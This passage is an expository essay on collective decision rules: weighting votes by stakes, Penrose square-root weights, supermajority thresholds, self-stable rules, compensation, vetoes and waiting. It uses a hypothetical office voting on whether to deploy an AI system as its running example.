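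Weighting the residents' votes by their stakes reverses the result, with 1,000 weighted votes for the proposal and 90 against. The city wouldn't need to know the stakes exactly. There are nine homeowners for every renter, so the proposal passes as long as the city gives each renter more than nine times a homeowner's weight. More generally, Flanigan and colleagues show that if the weights exaggerate some people's stakes by up to a factor of δ, the worst-case ratio grows by at most the same factor.

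When there are two options and votes are weighted accurately by stakes, the better option always wins, as the Rae–Taylor–Fleurbaey theorem implies. With more options, the guarantee is weaker. Suppose there are m options, each voter names a favourite, and the option with the most stake behind it wins. A voter's stake is now how much better their best option is for them than their worst. Flanigan and colleagues prove that the best option is at most m times as good as the winner.

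The reason is easiest to see when everyone's worst option is worth nothing to them. An option's total welfare is then at most the sum of all stakes, which is what people would get if everyone could have their favourite at once. With m options, the winner has at least 1/m of the total stake behind it, so it gives at least 1/m of that maximum.

Without using chance, no rule based only on rankings and stakes can guarantee much more than this. Suppose half of a group most wants to launch an AI system now, the other half most wants never to launch it, and everyone ranks a year of testing second. Everyone has a stake of 1. Testing might be almost as good as each person's favourite or almost worthless to all of them, with the same ballots and stakes. A rule that chooses testing may therefore get almost nothing, and a rule that chooses either of the other options may get only about half of what testing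 would have given. With m options, no such rule can guarantee a ratio better than m − 1 between the total value of the best option and that of the one it chooses.

Knowing the stakes doesn't improve the worst case for most well-known rules that use full rankings, because these rules can elect an option that nobody ranks first, and such an option may be worth nothing to anyone. Flanigan and colleagues warn that this may be too pessimistic about ordinary elections, where many voters often rank the winner first. Rules that use chance can keep the ratio below m. When the stakes are known, a suitable lottery keeps it to roughly the square root of m.

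### Representatives of unequal groups

In *On the Weights of Nations*, Barberà and Jackson (2006) consider a union of countries, states or districts that may differ in size, each of which elects one representative. They show that total expected welfare is highest under a rule that weights each representative's vote and keeps the status quo unless the weighted votes for change reach a threshold.

A threshold other than half is useful when people would lose more from an unwanted change than from a missed one. In Azrieli's model, if a person expects a stake of a when they favour a change and b when they oppose it, their vote has a weight of a + b. The threshold is the sum of everyone's b, and the group makes a change if its supporters' combined weight exceeds that threshold. Suppose A has a stake of 1 in changes A favours and 3 in changes A opposes, while the four other voters always have stakes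 of 1. A's vote then has a weight of 4, each other vote has a weight of 2, and the threshold is 7 out of 12. A change needs the support of either A and two others, or all four others.

A group's weight depends on how much the whole group has at stake. Suppose each member has a personal stake of 1 and the representative votes with the local majority. If the majority wins, its members benefit and the minority is harmed, so the group's net gain is the difference in size between the two sides.

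If everyone's preference is an independent coin toss, the expected margin between the two sides in a group of n people is about 0.8√n. That is 80 in a district of 10,000 people and 800 in a district of a million. The larger district has a hundred times as many people, but its expected margin, and so its stake, is only ten times as large, so its representative should have ten times the weight. But if each district typically splits 60 to 40, the margins are 2,000 and 200,000, and the larger district's representative should have a hundred times the weight.

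As Kikuchi reports, Barberà and Jackson's result gives each group a weight proportional to its population when preferences are correlated within groups and independent between them. When everyone's preferences are independent, the weight should instead be proportional to the square root of population. Both formulas apply when average stakes are the same in every group. If people in one group had three times as much at stake as people elsewhere, the same reasoning would triple its weight.

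Lionel Penrose gave an older justification for the square root in 1946, when he proposed it as a way to give every citizen of a union equal influence, whatever the size of their country. If people vote independently, one person's chance of deciding a vote in a country of n people is proportional to 1/√n. To equalize citizens' influence, their representative's chance of deciding the union's vote should therefore be proportional to √n.

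In *On the Democratic Weights of Nations*, Kurz, Maaser and Napel (2015) reach the same answer for decisions over a range of options, such as the level of a tax, and they too find that it depends heavily on independence. When opinion differs between constituencies, equal influence soon requires weights proportional to population. They estimate that voting weights in the Council of the European Union under the Treaty of Nice were roughly proportional to the square root of population. Germany had 15.9 per cent of the EU's population and 8.2 per cent of the votes, while Malta had 0.1 per cent and 0.9 per cent.

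People who share a government, an economy and the same news often lean the same way, so it is hard to believe that people within a country vote independently. That favours making each country's weight closer to proportional to its population.

### When nobody knows the probabilities

The calculation for the office assumes that every combination of ballots is equally likely. A group choosing a rule for decisions about a new technology may have no idea how likely each combination is. It might still want to rule out an embarrassing outcome in which nobody gets their way more than half the time. In that case, the group could do at least as well for everyone by always doing the opposite of what the rule says.

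Nakada and colleagues ask which voting rules are robust, meaning that at least one person has a responsiveness above one half for every possible set of probabilities.

Their main result is that, among rules that leave nothing to chance, the robust ones are exactly the weighted majority rules that have no negative weights and can never produce a tie. Such rules pass because the winning side always has more than half the weight. The weighted average of people's responsiveness is therefore above one half, so at least one person's responsiveness must be too. The proof that no other rule passes is harder and uses a theorem about systems of inequalities that John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern published in 1944.

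The following two rules fail the test. Suppose the office requires unanimity for any change, and every proposal has exactly one opponent, who is equally likely to be any of the five. The opponent always wins, so each person gets their way only one time in five. If the office instead requires four votes out of five, and every proposal has exactly three supporters, chosen at random, the two opponents always win, so each person gets their way two times in five.

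A group that knows something about how its members are likely to vote can accept more voting rules. Nakada and colleagues consider a group of nine that needs six votes to make a change. This rule goes against the majority only when exactly five people are in favour, so average responsiveness stays above one half as long as those five-to-four votes make up less than half of all votes.

The people choosing the rule must also share the same set of possible probabilities. If each person may have a different view of the odds, only a dictatorship is certain to meet the requirement that at least one person expects, on their own view, to win more than half the time.

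In a group with an odd number of members, simple majority rule is the only robust rule that treats everyone alike. No such rule exists for an even number of members, because equal votes can tie. Giving one member a casting vote breaks ties but gives that member slightly more weight than the others.

If the rule need not treat everyone alike, many different sets of weights pass the test. In the office example, equal weights pass, and so do weights of 3, 1, 1, 1 and 1. Making either A or C a dictator also passes, even though C has only a third of A's stake. The test supports weighted majority rules as a class, but it can't show that weights should match stakes because it uses no information about stakes.

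The choice of vote weights determines whether the simple or the stake-weighted average of responsiveness stays above one half. Suppose A and B oppose every proposal and C, D and E support every one, but A and B together have more at stake. With equal votes, three of the five people get their way each time, so average responsiveness is 3/5, but total welfare falls by 1 with every decision. If votes are weighted by stakes, A and B always win, which lowers average responsiveness to 2/5 but makes total welfare rise by 1 each time.

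## How the argument changes with what people know, and when they know it

Votes weighted by stakes give the office a higher expected total than equal votes, 3.125 against 2.625, but none of the five people receives the total. Each will judge a rule by what it is worth to them, which depends on what they know when they choose it. They may know how large their stake will be, which side they will take, both, or neither. If they know neither, it also matters whether the group will be able to measure stakes when a decision comes up.

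The table shows what each person can expect to gain from a decision in four situations. In the first three rows, all 32 combinations of ballots are equally likely. In the last row, A and B oppose the AI system and C, D and E favour it.

| What people know when they choose the rule | Equal votes | Stake-weighted votes | Preferred rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neither side nor stake, and nobody can measure stakes later | 0.525 each | Not possible | Equal votes for all five |
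| Neither side nor stake, but the group can measure stakes later | 0.525 each | 0.625 each | Weights for all five |
| Their stakes but not their sides | A 1.125, others 0.375 | A 2.625, others 0.125 | Weights for A, equal votes for the rest |
| Their stakes and their sides | A −3, B −1, others +1 | A +3, B +1, others −1 | Weights for A and B, equal votes for C, D and E |

### When nobody knows their stake

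Suppose each decision will matter three times as much to one of the five people as to each of the others, and each person is equally likely to be the one with more at stake. If the others each have a stake of 1, everyone's average stake is 1.4. With equal votes, each person expects to gain 3/8 of that, or 0.525.

If the group can't measure stakes, it has no good way to improve on this. It could draw lots once and give the winner three votes in every decision, regardless of who had the most at stake. The winner would expect to gain 1.225 and each of the others 0.175, so before the draw each person would expect only 0.385. Asking people for their stakes wouldn't help either, since everyone would claim 3 and the votes would be equal again.

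If the group can measure stakes when a decision arrives, all five people can expect to do better with weighted votes. Each has a one-in-five chance of having the large stake, which brings an average gain of 2.625, and a four-in-five chance of having a small one, which brings 0.125. The overall average is 0.625. They get their way in 63.75 per cent of decisions instead of 68.75 per cent, but they win more of the votes that matter most to them. The chance of having the large stake and losing falls from 1 in 16 to 1 in 80, so a cautious person would also choose weights. Weighting is worth 0.1 per person per decision, so it would be unwise to spend more than that on measuring stakes.

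In this case the five actually have the equal chances that Harsanyi asked people to imagine, so the same calculation gives them a self-interested reason to accept weights as well as a moral one.

### When people know their stakes but not their sides

If everyone can foresee that A will always have the large stake, they no longer agree. A prefers weighted votes, while the others prefer equal votes even if they accept that A has more to lose.

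A could restore agreement by compensating the other four. Weights would raise A's expected gain by 1.5 per decision and lower the other four's combined expected gain by 1.0. If A pays each of them more than 0.25 and less than 0.375 per decision, all five are better off than with equal votes. A payment of 0.35 each would leave everyone ahead by 0.1. A would owe the money whether or not the vote went A's way, because the payment is for the extra weight.

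This only works if money can make up for the other losses at stake and if A can afford to pay. It also makes the person most exposed to a decision pay less exposed people for protection. The group must know A's stake to set a fixed price, though a market in votes might avoid that. *One Man, One Bid* proposes letting people buy votes at a cost that rises with the square of the number they buy. Each person then receives a rebate equal to the average of what the others paid, so money flows from people who buy many votes to people who buy few. In a laboratory test, groups tried both this scheme and ordinary voting, and clearly favoured the bidding scheme when choosing which to keep using.

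However, people do not always accept a more efficient rule. In *Flip a coin or vote?*, Hoffmann and Renes (2021) found that participants' unwillingness to take part can block such a rule, although they resist it less if the less efficient alternative is risky. In an earlier version of the paper, they found that people's preferences between rules depended on their own expected earnings.

People can also agree on weighted votes without payments if the large stake rotates. Suppose A has it in the first decision, B in the second and so on, and everyone knows this schedule in advance. If the weights follow the stakes, each person can expect to gain 2.625 once and 0.125 four times, for a total of 3.125 over the five decisions. With equal votes, each can expect to gain 1.125 once and 0.375 four times, for a total of 2.625. All five therefore prefer weighted votes, even though they know their stakes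 in advance.

The turns don't have to be equal. A person gains 1.5 from the weights when the large stake is theirs and loses 0.25 when it is someone else's, so they gain overall if they have the large stake in more than one decision in seven. In a series of 20 decisions, A could have it eight times and each of the others three times, and all five would still prefer weights.

The agreement is hard to keep. After the first decision, A expects to gain only 0.5 from the remaining four decisions with weighted votes, but 1.5 with equal votes. A would then be better off abandoning the agreement, and B, C, D and E will expect A to do so unless something binds A to it.

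A long series of decisions may also make it easier to find out how much people have at stake. *Tailored Bayesian Mechanisms* (Engelmann and Grüner, 2017) points to research on bundling several decisions, which can give people a reason to reveal how much each one matters to them. The office could, for example, give everyone seven votes to spread over five decisions. Someone who spent three votes on each of the first two decisions would have only one left for the other three.

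### When people know their sides

Once the five know their sides, choosing the rule is the same as choosing the result, so no rule is prudent for all of them. A coin toss would give everyone an expected gain of zero. A and B prefer that to equal votes, and C, D and E prefer it to weighted votes.

Even without knowing how others will vote, an opponent of the system can tell that they do best if deployment requires unanimity, because their own vote can then block it. A supporter does best if one vote in favour is enough. Schmitz and Tröger find that everyone still prefers majority rule at this stage, but they compare it only with other rules that favour neither option.

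A and B could still pay the other three to keep the system out. Compared with deployment, A and B would gain 6 and 2 from keeping it out, and the other three would lose 2 each, so a total payment between 6 and 8 would leave both sides better off. But A and B would be buying the decision, and anyone who expected such an offer would have a reason to pretend to support the system.

### Not knowing who will be hurt when the vote takes place

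So far, everyone has known their own interests when they vote, but sometimes people don't. Suppose that, compared with not deploying the system, deployment would benefit four of the five by 1 each and harm the other by 6, but nobody can tell before the vote who will be harmed. Each person has a four-in-five chance of gaining 1 and a one-in-five chance of losing 6, for an average loss of 0.4. All five vote against deployment, which would have lowered total welfare by 2. If the harm were only 3, each would expect to gain 0.2, all five would vote in favour and total welfare would rise by 1.

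Equal votes take account of the size of the harm here because every voter bears a fifth of the risk. Weighting the votes would not change the result, since everyone has the same expected stake. But if the five learn before the vote that A would lose 6, the other four can deploy the system by four votes to one. Ignorance about stakes when choosing a rule can make equal votes prudent, but equal votes take account of a loss concentrated on one person because the voters still don't know, when they vote, who would bear it.

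This result holds only if people judge the odds correctly and share the same risk. Equal votes can produce the wrong decision when only some voters are uncertain. *Resistance to Reform* (Fernandez and Rodrik, 1991) uses this to explain why governments often fail to adopt reforms that economists think would raise total income.

Suppose a reform would make each of 100 people either better or worse off by 1. Forty-nine know that they would gain. The other 51 know that 20 of them would gain and 31 would lose, but not which. Each of the 51 therefore expects to lose 11/51, or about 0.22, and votes against. The reform fails by 51 votes to 49, although 69 people would have gained and the group's total gain would have been 38.

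The reform can fail even if nobody is afraid of risk or mistaken about it, and all 100 people know that 69 of them would gain. It would pass by 69 to 31 if everyone also knew whether they themselves would gain, and unanimously if nobody did, because each person would then expect to gain 0.38. It fails because the 51 uncertain voters are a majority and consider only their own prospects, which don't include the gains of the other 49.

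Weighting votes by expected stakes would reverse the result. The 49 supporters each have 1 at stake and the 51 opponents each have about 0.22, so the reform would pass by 49 to about 11. The sure winners could also promise each of the others slightly more than 0.22, at a total cost of just over 11. Fernandez and Rodrik observe that economists usually assume such transfers are unavailable.

In Fernandez and Rodrik's own example, 40 per cent of people are certain to gain. The other 60 per cent don't know whether they will gain, and one third of them would. Fernandez and Rodrik apply the argument to free trade, which moves workers from shrinking industries to growing ones. In their model, workers learn how well they would do in a new industry only after paying to prepare for it. They think this helps to explain what happened in Taiwan and South Korea in the early 1960s, Chile in the 1970s and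 Turkey in the 1980s. In each case, an authoritarian government opened up trade against the wishes of businesses, which later became the strongest defenders of the policy.

Uncertainty can also help a reform to pass when most people will lose from it. In another of Fernandez and Rodrik's examples, 30 per cent of people would gain 0.3 each and 70 per cent would lose 0.067 each. One person in ten knows they will gain, and the others have an expected gain of 0.015 each, so everyone votes in favour. Afterwards, the 70 per cent who lost can vote to repeal the reform, even though its total gains exceed its total losses.

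When voters reject a reform, by contrast, nobody finds out who would have gained from it, so a second vote is likely to go the same way. Fernandez and Rodrik conclude that uncertainty about individual gains and losses favours the status quo overall. *Resistance to Reform* (2004), a comment on their article with the same main title, replies that a reform also encourages people to move into the activities it benefits. Those who move will vote to keep it, even if they would have rejected it had they known beforehand how they would fare.

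### Agreement based on incompatible beliefs

A group may agree on a rule because its members don't know who will win, or because each member wrongly expects to win. Philippe Mongin called the second kind of agreement, which rests on conflicting expectations, spurious unanimity. In the example from Nakada and colleagues, both sides supported the two-thirds rule because each expected to win.

In the office, all five might accept majority rule because each thinks they have an 80 per cent chance of winning the next vote. Those chances add up to 4, which implies four winners on average. That may be right if most votes split four to one. If votes usually split three to two, there are usually only three winners, and at least some of the five are overconfident. Their agreement would then be weak evidence that the rule serves everyone's interests, since some of them accepted it because they overestimated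 their chances.

This problem has been hard to solve in general. *When is it (im)possible to respect all individuals' preferences under uncertainty?* (2025) recounts how Hylland and Zeckhauser in 1979, and Mongin in the 1990s, showed that a seemingly reasonable requirement, that a group prefer one plan to another whenever all its members do, can make one member a dictator. This happens when members disagree about probabilities and the group must maximize expected benefit according to a single set of probabilities.

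According to *Reservation of Judgment and Robust Collective Decisions* (2025), spurious unanimity can arise even when everyone accepts the same set of possible probabilities. Respecting unanimity only when people's beliefs are compatible therefore does not always avoid the problem. Suppose F and G agree that an AI system has between a 40 and a 60 per cent chance of working. F would win a bet if it worked, and G would win if it failed. If both are cautious, F will assume a 40 per cent chance that it works and G a 60 per cent chance, so both will refuse the bet, for reasons that cannot both be right.

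Two people can also agree about the odds because each lacks information the other has. *Belief-Averaged Relative Utilitarianism* (2020) describes this problem, which Mongin and Marcus Pivato called complementary ignorance. In a race between three horses, F might know only that horse 1 will not win, and G only that horse 2 will not. Each thinks horse 3 has a one-half chance, so both are indifferent between betting on horse 3 and betting on the other two together. If they shared what they knew, they would see that horse 3 was certain to win.

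Sharing information before choosing a voting rule can therefore expose false agreement, but can also destroy genuine agreement. If the five in the office pool what they know about a coming decision, they may discover who will be on which side and lose the uncertainty that allowed them to agree.

### Rules that voters can vote to replace

People usually keep learning after they choose a rule, and they may then want to change it. Nakada and colleagues describe Barberà and Jackson's (2004) work on self-stable rules. A rule is self-stable if no alternative could win enough support to replace it in a vote held under the rule itself.

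Stake-weighted voting fails this test in the office. Suppose the five agree to give a weight of 3 to whoever has the large stake and 1 to everyone else, while nobody knows who that will be, and then learn that it will always be A. The weights help A in ordinary decisions, but B, C, D and E would support a return to equal votes, and their combined weight of 4 beats A's 3. If A's stake and weight were 10, A could block the change alone.

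A proposal to replace equal votes with those weights would fail, because only A would vote for it. Any proposal to change the number of votes needed would also fail, provided that everyone is still equally likely to take either side. All five would then prefer simple majority rule to any other threshold, so if they started with a unanimity requirement, they would all vote to replace it with simple majority rule.

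Accounts of Barberà and Jackson's general result differ. *Centralization and Stability in Formal Constitutions* (2025) says they proved that simple majority is the only stable rule when a group uses one rule both for ordinary decisions and for changing that rule. Nakada and colleagues say Barberà and Jackson showed that a self-stable rule may not exist, even among rules that treat voters alike, and found conditions under which one does. Both accounts could be correct if they rest on different assumptions about voters. The first fits the office, where everyone has the same prospects.

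Azrieli and Kim (2016) extended the question to rules that give people different weights. Equal votes are more vulnerable when such rules are possible. The same self-interest that leads the other four people to refuse A extra votes could lead C, D and E to use their majority to take the vote away from A and B. Each of the three would then have a responsiveness of 3/4, as in Rae's bloc of three, but the rule itself would guarantee it. The new rule would be self-stable, because no other rule would let any two of them both get their way more than three quarters of the time.

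A group can guard against this by making the voting rule harder to change than an ordinary decision. Barberà and Jackson also considered such constitutions, including one that requires a two-thirds majority for amendments and a simple majority for everything else. If the office required all five people to consent to a new rule, it could keep the four who later regretted the stake weights chosen in ignorance from replacing them, but a bad rule would be just as hard to replace.

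### Experiments on choosing a rule

Grüner, Engelmann and colleagues (2020), in *Minority Protection in Voting Mechanisms*, tested how well people choose a voting rule before they know their own interests. Participants in groups of five learned what a project might pay or cost each member and how likely each amount was. They then proposed how many votes the project should need to pass. After that, they learned what they would personally gain or lose and voted under a rule drawn at random from the proposals.

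When everyone has the same prospects, the best threshold in Azrieli's model depends only on the size of the group, n, the average winner's gain, G, and the average loser's loss, L. The number of votes in favour, k, must satisfy

k > nL / (G + L)

If each winner gains €2 and each loser loses €5, total gains exceed total losses only when k, the number of winners, is greater than 25/7, so the project should need four votes out of five. The chance of being a loser doesn't change this threshold, because by the time of the vote the ballots show how many losers there are.

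*Preventing the Tyranny of the Majority* (Engelmann, Grüner and colleagues, 2017), an earlier paper on the same experiment, reports that each of 130 participants proposed a voting rule for 21 different sets of possible gains and losses. When unanimity was the best rule, 48 per cent proposed it, but only 35 per cent proposed a simple majority when that was best. One participant proposed the best rule all 21 times. Participants also proposed rules that required more votes when losses were more likely, although the likelihood of losses should not have affected their choice.

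On average, the proposed rules would have secured 63 per cent of the possible benefit, more than a fixed simple majority would have. Many people evidently understand that a minority with a lot to lose needs protection, and that they might belong to it. But every available rule treated participants alike, so the experiment can't show whether people would have given extra votes to a particular person.

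Engelmann and Grüner ran a similar experiment in which people first learned privately what they stood to gain or lose. In one version, with 45 participants, the amounts ranged from a loss of €7 to a gain of €7. A selfish person would propose that one vote is enough if they stood to gain, and unanimity if they stood to lose. When at least €1 was at stake, roughly four fifths or more of proposals were selfish. At 50 cents or less, more than half were still selfish, but 29 per cent were for a simple majority or a compromise between that and the selfish rule.

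In another version, with 55 participants, each person had a 20 per cent chance of gaining €14 from the project and an 80 per cent chance of losing €1. One winner's gain outweighs four losses, so the group's total payoff is highest if one vote is enough to approve the project. Of the proposals from people who would lose €1, 56 per cent were for unanimity, but 19 per cent would let a single supporter decide. On this evidence, some of A's colleagues might accept stake weights that disadvantage them only slightly, but most probably would not.

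It is less clear that letting people choose the rule made them better off. They earned an average of €1.30 each per round, compared with the €0.44 that Engelmann and Grüner calculated for selfish voting under a simple majority. But another 55 participants, who used a simple majority, voted less selfishly than that calculation assumed. People who chose their rule earned about €0.47 more than these participants. That difference is far from statistically significant, so it does not support the abstract's claim that groups choosing their own rule did better.

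Grüner and colleagues also mention experiments by Matthias Weber, on representatives of groups of different sizes, and by Hoffmann and Renes. Both found that people generally choose different rules before and after they learn their own position.

Weidinger, McKee and colleagues (2023), in *Using the Veil of Ignorance to align AI systems*, studied principles for an AI assistant instead of voting rules. In five online studies, 2,508 people each played a tree-harvesting game with three computer-controlled players, and some players had much better positions than others. Each participant chose whether the assistant should help whoever was worst off or maximize the group's total harvest. Some chose before learning their own position and others chose afterwards.

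In four of the five studies, people who did not know their position were more likely to help the worst off. Their odds of doing so were 9.3 times as high in the first study, which was small, and 2.6 and 2.2 times as high in the two largest. In the fifth study, the researchers replaced the descriptions of the principles with the labels "Principle A" and "Principle B" and found no significant difference.

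Choices made without knowing one's position also tended to last. After the game, the researchers moved participants to new positions and asked whether they would choose the same principle again. In the second study, some people who had chosen to help the worst off would now have gained by switching. Among them, 66 per cent of those who had chosen without knowing their position kept their choice, compared with 30 per cent of those who had known it.

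These results offer little support for an argument based on self-interest alone. Someone with an equal chance of being in any position would maximize their own expected harvest by maximizing the group's total, yet people who didn't know their position were more likely to help the worst off. Caution could explain that, but in the first study attitudes to risk accounted for only 6.5 per cent of the variation in the choices of people who didn't know their position. Whether people mentioned fairness when explaining their choices accounted for 51.2 per cent. In PsyPost's *DeepMind scientists demonstrate the value of using the veil of ignorance* (2023), the researchers said they would like to see the experiment repeated with other uses of AI and in more regions and cultures.

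## Large losses that cannot be undone

A person with an 11/16 chance of getting their way in each of 100 independent decisions can expect to win about 69, give or take 5. Their chance of winning fewer than half is about 3 in 100,000. If they face only one decision at the same odds, their chance of losing it is 31 per cent.

The expected gain per decision is the same in both cases, so a person who cares only about averages should accept majority rule even for a single vote. Most people also care how far the result might fall short of the average, and a long series of votes makes a large shortfall unlikely. Buchanan and Tullock rely on this in *The Rule of Unanimity*, another chapter of *The Calculus of Consent*. They imagine each person weighing the votes they expect to win against those they expect to lose, which Buchanan and Tullock say is possible only because people expect a series of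 separate choices.

A long series of decisions doesn't help if one outweighs all the others. Suppose A faces 99 decisions with a stake of 1 and one with a stake of 100. Winning all 99 small ones would not make up for losing the large one. If a single defeat would ruin A, each further vote adds to the risk. With an 11/16 chance of winning each vote, A would have a 2.4 per cent chance of winning ten in a row. Human extinction, which some researchers consider a real risk from advanced AI, would end the series for everyone.

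Repeated decisions don't make up for a rule that does badly on average, either. Suppose every proposal in the office benefits three people by 1 each and costs the other two 5 each, with the losers chosen at random. Majority rule adopts every proposal and the group loses 7 each time, so after 100 decisions each person can expect to be 140 worse off. *The Optimal Majority Threshold as a Function of the Variation Coefficient* (2018) likewise finds, in a model of self-interested voters, that a minority's total losses can systematically exceed the majority's total gains when conditions are unfavourable. Choosing the best voting threshold for the conditions removes these average losses.

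### Raising the threshold

The best threshold in the experiment by Grüner and colleagues comes from comparing total gains with total losses. If each of k supporters would gain g and each of the other n − k people would lose l, a change raises total welfare when kg is greater than (n − k)l. The share in favour must therefore satisfy

k/n > l/(g + l)

If each supporter would gain as much as each opponent would lose, a change needs more than half the votes for total gains to exceed total losses. If each opponent would lose nine times as much as each supporter would gain, it needs more than nine tenths, or at least 91 votes out of 100. With exactly 90 votes, the supporters' total gain of 90 would equal the opponents' total loss of 90. If losses were 99 times as large as gains, all 100 people would have to agree. If each supporter would instead gain nine times what each opponent would lose, 11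 votes would be enough.

When everyone has the same prospects, this threshold is also the prudent choice for each person. Azrieli, Jain and Kim (2025) show in *Anonymous voting in a heterogeneous society* that if preferences are independent, such a group can't do better by asking people how strongly they feel. Schmitz and Tröger reach a similar result.

The formula changes how many votes are needed, but every vote still counts equally. In Azrieli's earlier model, a person's voting weight was the sum of what they would lose from an unwanted change and what they would gain from a wanted one. If g and l are the same for everyone, so are the weights. A large potential loss that everyone shares is therefore a reason to require more votes, but not to give some people more votes than others.

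A higher threshold is a crude remedy when only some people have much to lose. In an example from Azrieli and colleagues, two people are each equally likely to gain 10 from a reform or lose 100, and a third is equally likely to gain or lose 1. Simple majority rule would give the group an expected loss of 17.25. The best rule with equal votes requires unanimity, which gives an expected gain of about 2.6. But the third person can then block a reform worth 10 to each of the others to avoid losing 1. If only the other two had votes and both had to agree, the expected gain would be 5.

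Azrieli and colleagues also construct a rule that achieves a gain of 5 while treating everyone's reports alike. Each person reports how much they would gain or lose, and the reform passes if the reports are 10, 10 and −1. To remove any advantage from lying, the reform must also pass if all three people report a loss of 100. Those reports should never occur if the group is right about everyone's prospects, but a group facing a possible disaster would be unwise to rely on that.

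### Caution

Risk-averse people mind a loss more than they welcome an equal gain. The threshold formula still applies if g and l measure how much the gain and the loss matter to people. Suppose everyone has savings of 100 and values wealth by its logarithm, so halving their savings is as bad as doubling them is good. A proposal would raise some people's savings and reduce others' by the same amount.

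If the amount is 1, the prudent threshold is still 51 votes out of 100. It rises to 64 if the amount is 50, and to 79 if it is 90. Risk aversion therefore has little effect on the best rule for small decisions, but a large one when people could lose nearly everything. As long as everyone is equally cautious and equally exposed, risk aversion too raises the threshold without making the votes unequal.

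Attanasi, Corazzini and Passarelli (2016), in *Voting as a Lottery*, consider a voter who already knows which of two rival proposals they prefer but not how many others agree. If neither proposal reaches the threshold, nothing changes. When everyone has one vote, their formula for the voter's preferred threshold q becomes

q = n/2 + (n − 1)p(1 − p) ln R / [1 + (n − 1)(2p − 1)]

Here p is the voter's estimate of the chance that any other person shares their preference, and R is how much worse defeat would be than the status quo, divided by how much better victory would be. Risk aversion increases R.

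Suppose there are 101 voters and R is 9. A voter who thinks each of the others has a 60 per cent chance of agreeing with them wants a threshold of only about 53, because their opponents are unlikely to reach even that. If they put the chance at 52 per cent, they want a threshold of about 61. At 50 per cent, the formula gives a number above 101, so they want unanimity. So people who expect to be in the majority have little reason to want a high threshold, even if defeat would be terrible for them.

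Attanasi and colleagues also find that overconfident people react too strongly to news about how others will vote, and want too low a threshold when the news is good. But people who expect to be in a minority have more to lose from a bad rule. This strengthens their position when the whole group must agree on a constitution, so the constitution is likely to be fairly protective. *Risk aversion, overconfidence and private information as determinants of majority thresholds* (Attanasi, Corazzini and colleagues, 2014) reports a laboratory test in which more risk-averse voters did prefer higher thresholds.

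### The cost of agreement

Buchanan and Tullock's prudent person weighs the danger of unwanted decisions against the effort of reaching agreement, which rises very steeply near unanimity. If unwanted decisions were the only danger, this person would always choose unanimity, since nobody could then impose a loss on them.

For most government activities, the total of the two costs is lowest when the number who must agree is somewhere between one person and everyone. But some decisions could take away someone's property or basic rights. In their chapter on constitutions, Buchanan and Tullock expect the harm from these decisions to stay high until nearly everyone must agree, so a prudent person would accept a great deal of bargaining to be protected from them. If even the best rule would leave that person worse off than not acting collectively, they will prefer that the group not decide the matter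 at all.

Agreement becomes so hard to reach near unanimity because each person can hold out for a larger share. Suppose a project would benefit a hundred people by £10,000 in total. If all of them must agree, each can threaten to block it and demand most of the £10,000, even if they like the project. If only 80 must agree, the others can ignore anyone who demands too much and seek someone else's agreement instead. In *The Costs of Decision-Making*, Buchanan and Tullock point to towns where exceptions to zoning rules needed the consent of four fifths of nearby property owners, which was much easier to get than everyone's.

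Unanimity is also hard to reach in large groups even when nobody bargains. If each person has an independent 1 per cent chance of refusing, five people will all agree 95 per cent of the time and a hundred people 37 per cent of the time. A thousand people will all agree about once in 23,000 attempts.

Other economists count the benefits lost through rejected proposals as another drawback of unanimity. Messner and Polborn cite a 1998 reply to Buchanan and Tullock in which the economist Joel Guttman showed that unanimity blocks many projects that harm a few people but are worthwhile overall. In a symmetric case, simple majority rule minimizes the combined losses from adopting bad projects and rejecting good ones. A high threshold is therefore prudent when adopting a bad project would be much worse than rejecting a good one, but the possibility that some people will lose is not enough to justify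 it.

### Protecting a few people with much to lose

Suppose A would lose 10 from an AI system. In one version, each of the other four would gain 1, so the group would lose 6 in total. In another, each of them would gain 4, so the group would gain 6. The table shows what happens to each version if people vote in their own interests and don't bargain.

| Rule or protection | Others gain 1 each | Others gain 4 each |
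|---|---|---|
| Equal votes, simple majority | Adopted | Adopted |
| Equal votes, four out of five needed | Adopted | Adopted |
| A veto for A | Rejected | Rejected |
| A guaranteed right against this loss | Rejected | Rejected |
| Full compensation for A | Rejected | Adopted |
| Stake-weighted votes | Rejected | Adopted |

Requiring a supermajority doesn't help A, because it protects only minorities large enough to block a proposal. The renters in the Cambridge housing example were a tenth of the residents, so they could defeat a harmful proposal only if it needed more than 90 per cent of the vote. That threshold would also let any other tenth of the city block proposals that hardly affected them.

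A veto protects A however small a minority it is, but it also lets A stop a system that would benefit the others more than it would harm A. Some international bodies accept this drawback. Attanasi and colleagues note that members of the Council of the European Union and the UN Security Council can veto decisions that concern their crucial interests.

A guaranteed right is narrower. The office might agree in advance that no decision may leave anyone without an income, and decide everything else by ordinary vote. A would be protected without having to win a vote or bargain. But whoever writes the list of rights has to foresee which losses it should cover, and a new technology may cause harm that nobody expected.

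Compensation gives the right result in both versions. If the other four must pay A 10 between them, each pays 2.50, so they will reject a system that benefits each of them by 1 and accept one that benefits each of them by 4. A veto with bargaining can work the same way, since A could sell consent for anything above 10. *The Rule of Unanimity* treats requiring unanimous consent as equivalent to requiring winners to compensate losers, provided that bargaining costs nothing.

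Compensation is least useful for large losses that cannot be undone. Money cannot restore a life, and a company that causes more damage than it is worth cannot pay for all of it. Who pays also depends on whose consent is required. Buchanan and Tullock discuss a factory whose smoke dirties nearby homes. In their unanimous solution, the homeowners pay taxes to subsidize equipment that reduces the smoke, because the factory's owners must also agree to the change. If a harmful AI system were already running and any change required everyone's consent, A could likewise have to pay to have it switched off.

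### Waiting and reversing

The office could also try the system for a year and then vote again. This protects A only if the system can be removed and A has some say over whether it is. If A loses 10 from the trial and the other four benefit, the vote will be four to one to keep the system. A would need the right to end the system, or it would have to end automatically unless A agreed to continue.

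If even a trial could cause permanent harm, the group can only wait. Messner and Polborn (2012), in *The option to wait in collective decisions and optimal majority rules*, model a group that can adopt an irreversible project now or vote again once its members know more about how it will affect them. In their symmetric case, simple majority rule is best if the group can vote only once, but if it can wait, the best threshold is roughly between 63.6 per cent and two thirds, for any number of voters. One reason is that the group adopts the most attractive projects immediately, so those that reach a second vote are worse on average.

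The option to wait can nevertheless leave everyone worse off. Suppose a two-year project affects three people. Each year, each person is equally likely to gain 9 or lose 1, and when they vote, they know only their own result for the first year. If they must decide now or never, even someone who will lose 1 in the first year votes in favour, because they expect to gain 4 in the second. The project therefore always goes ahead, and before learning their first-year result, each person can expect to gain 8 from it.

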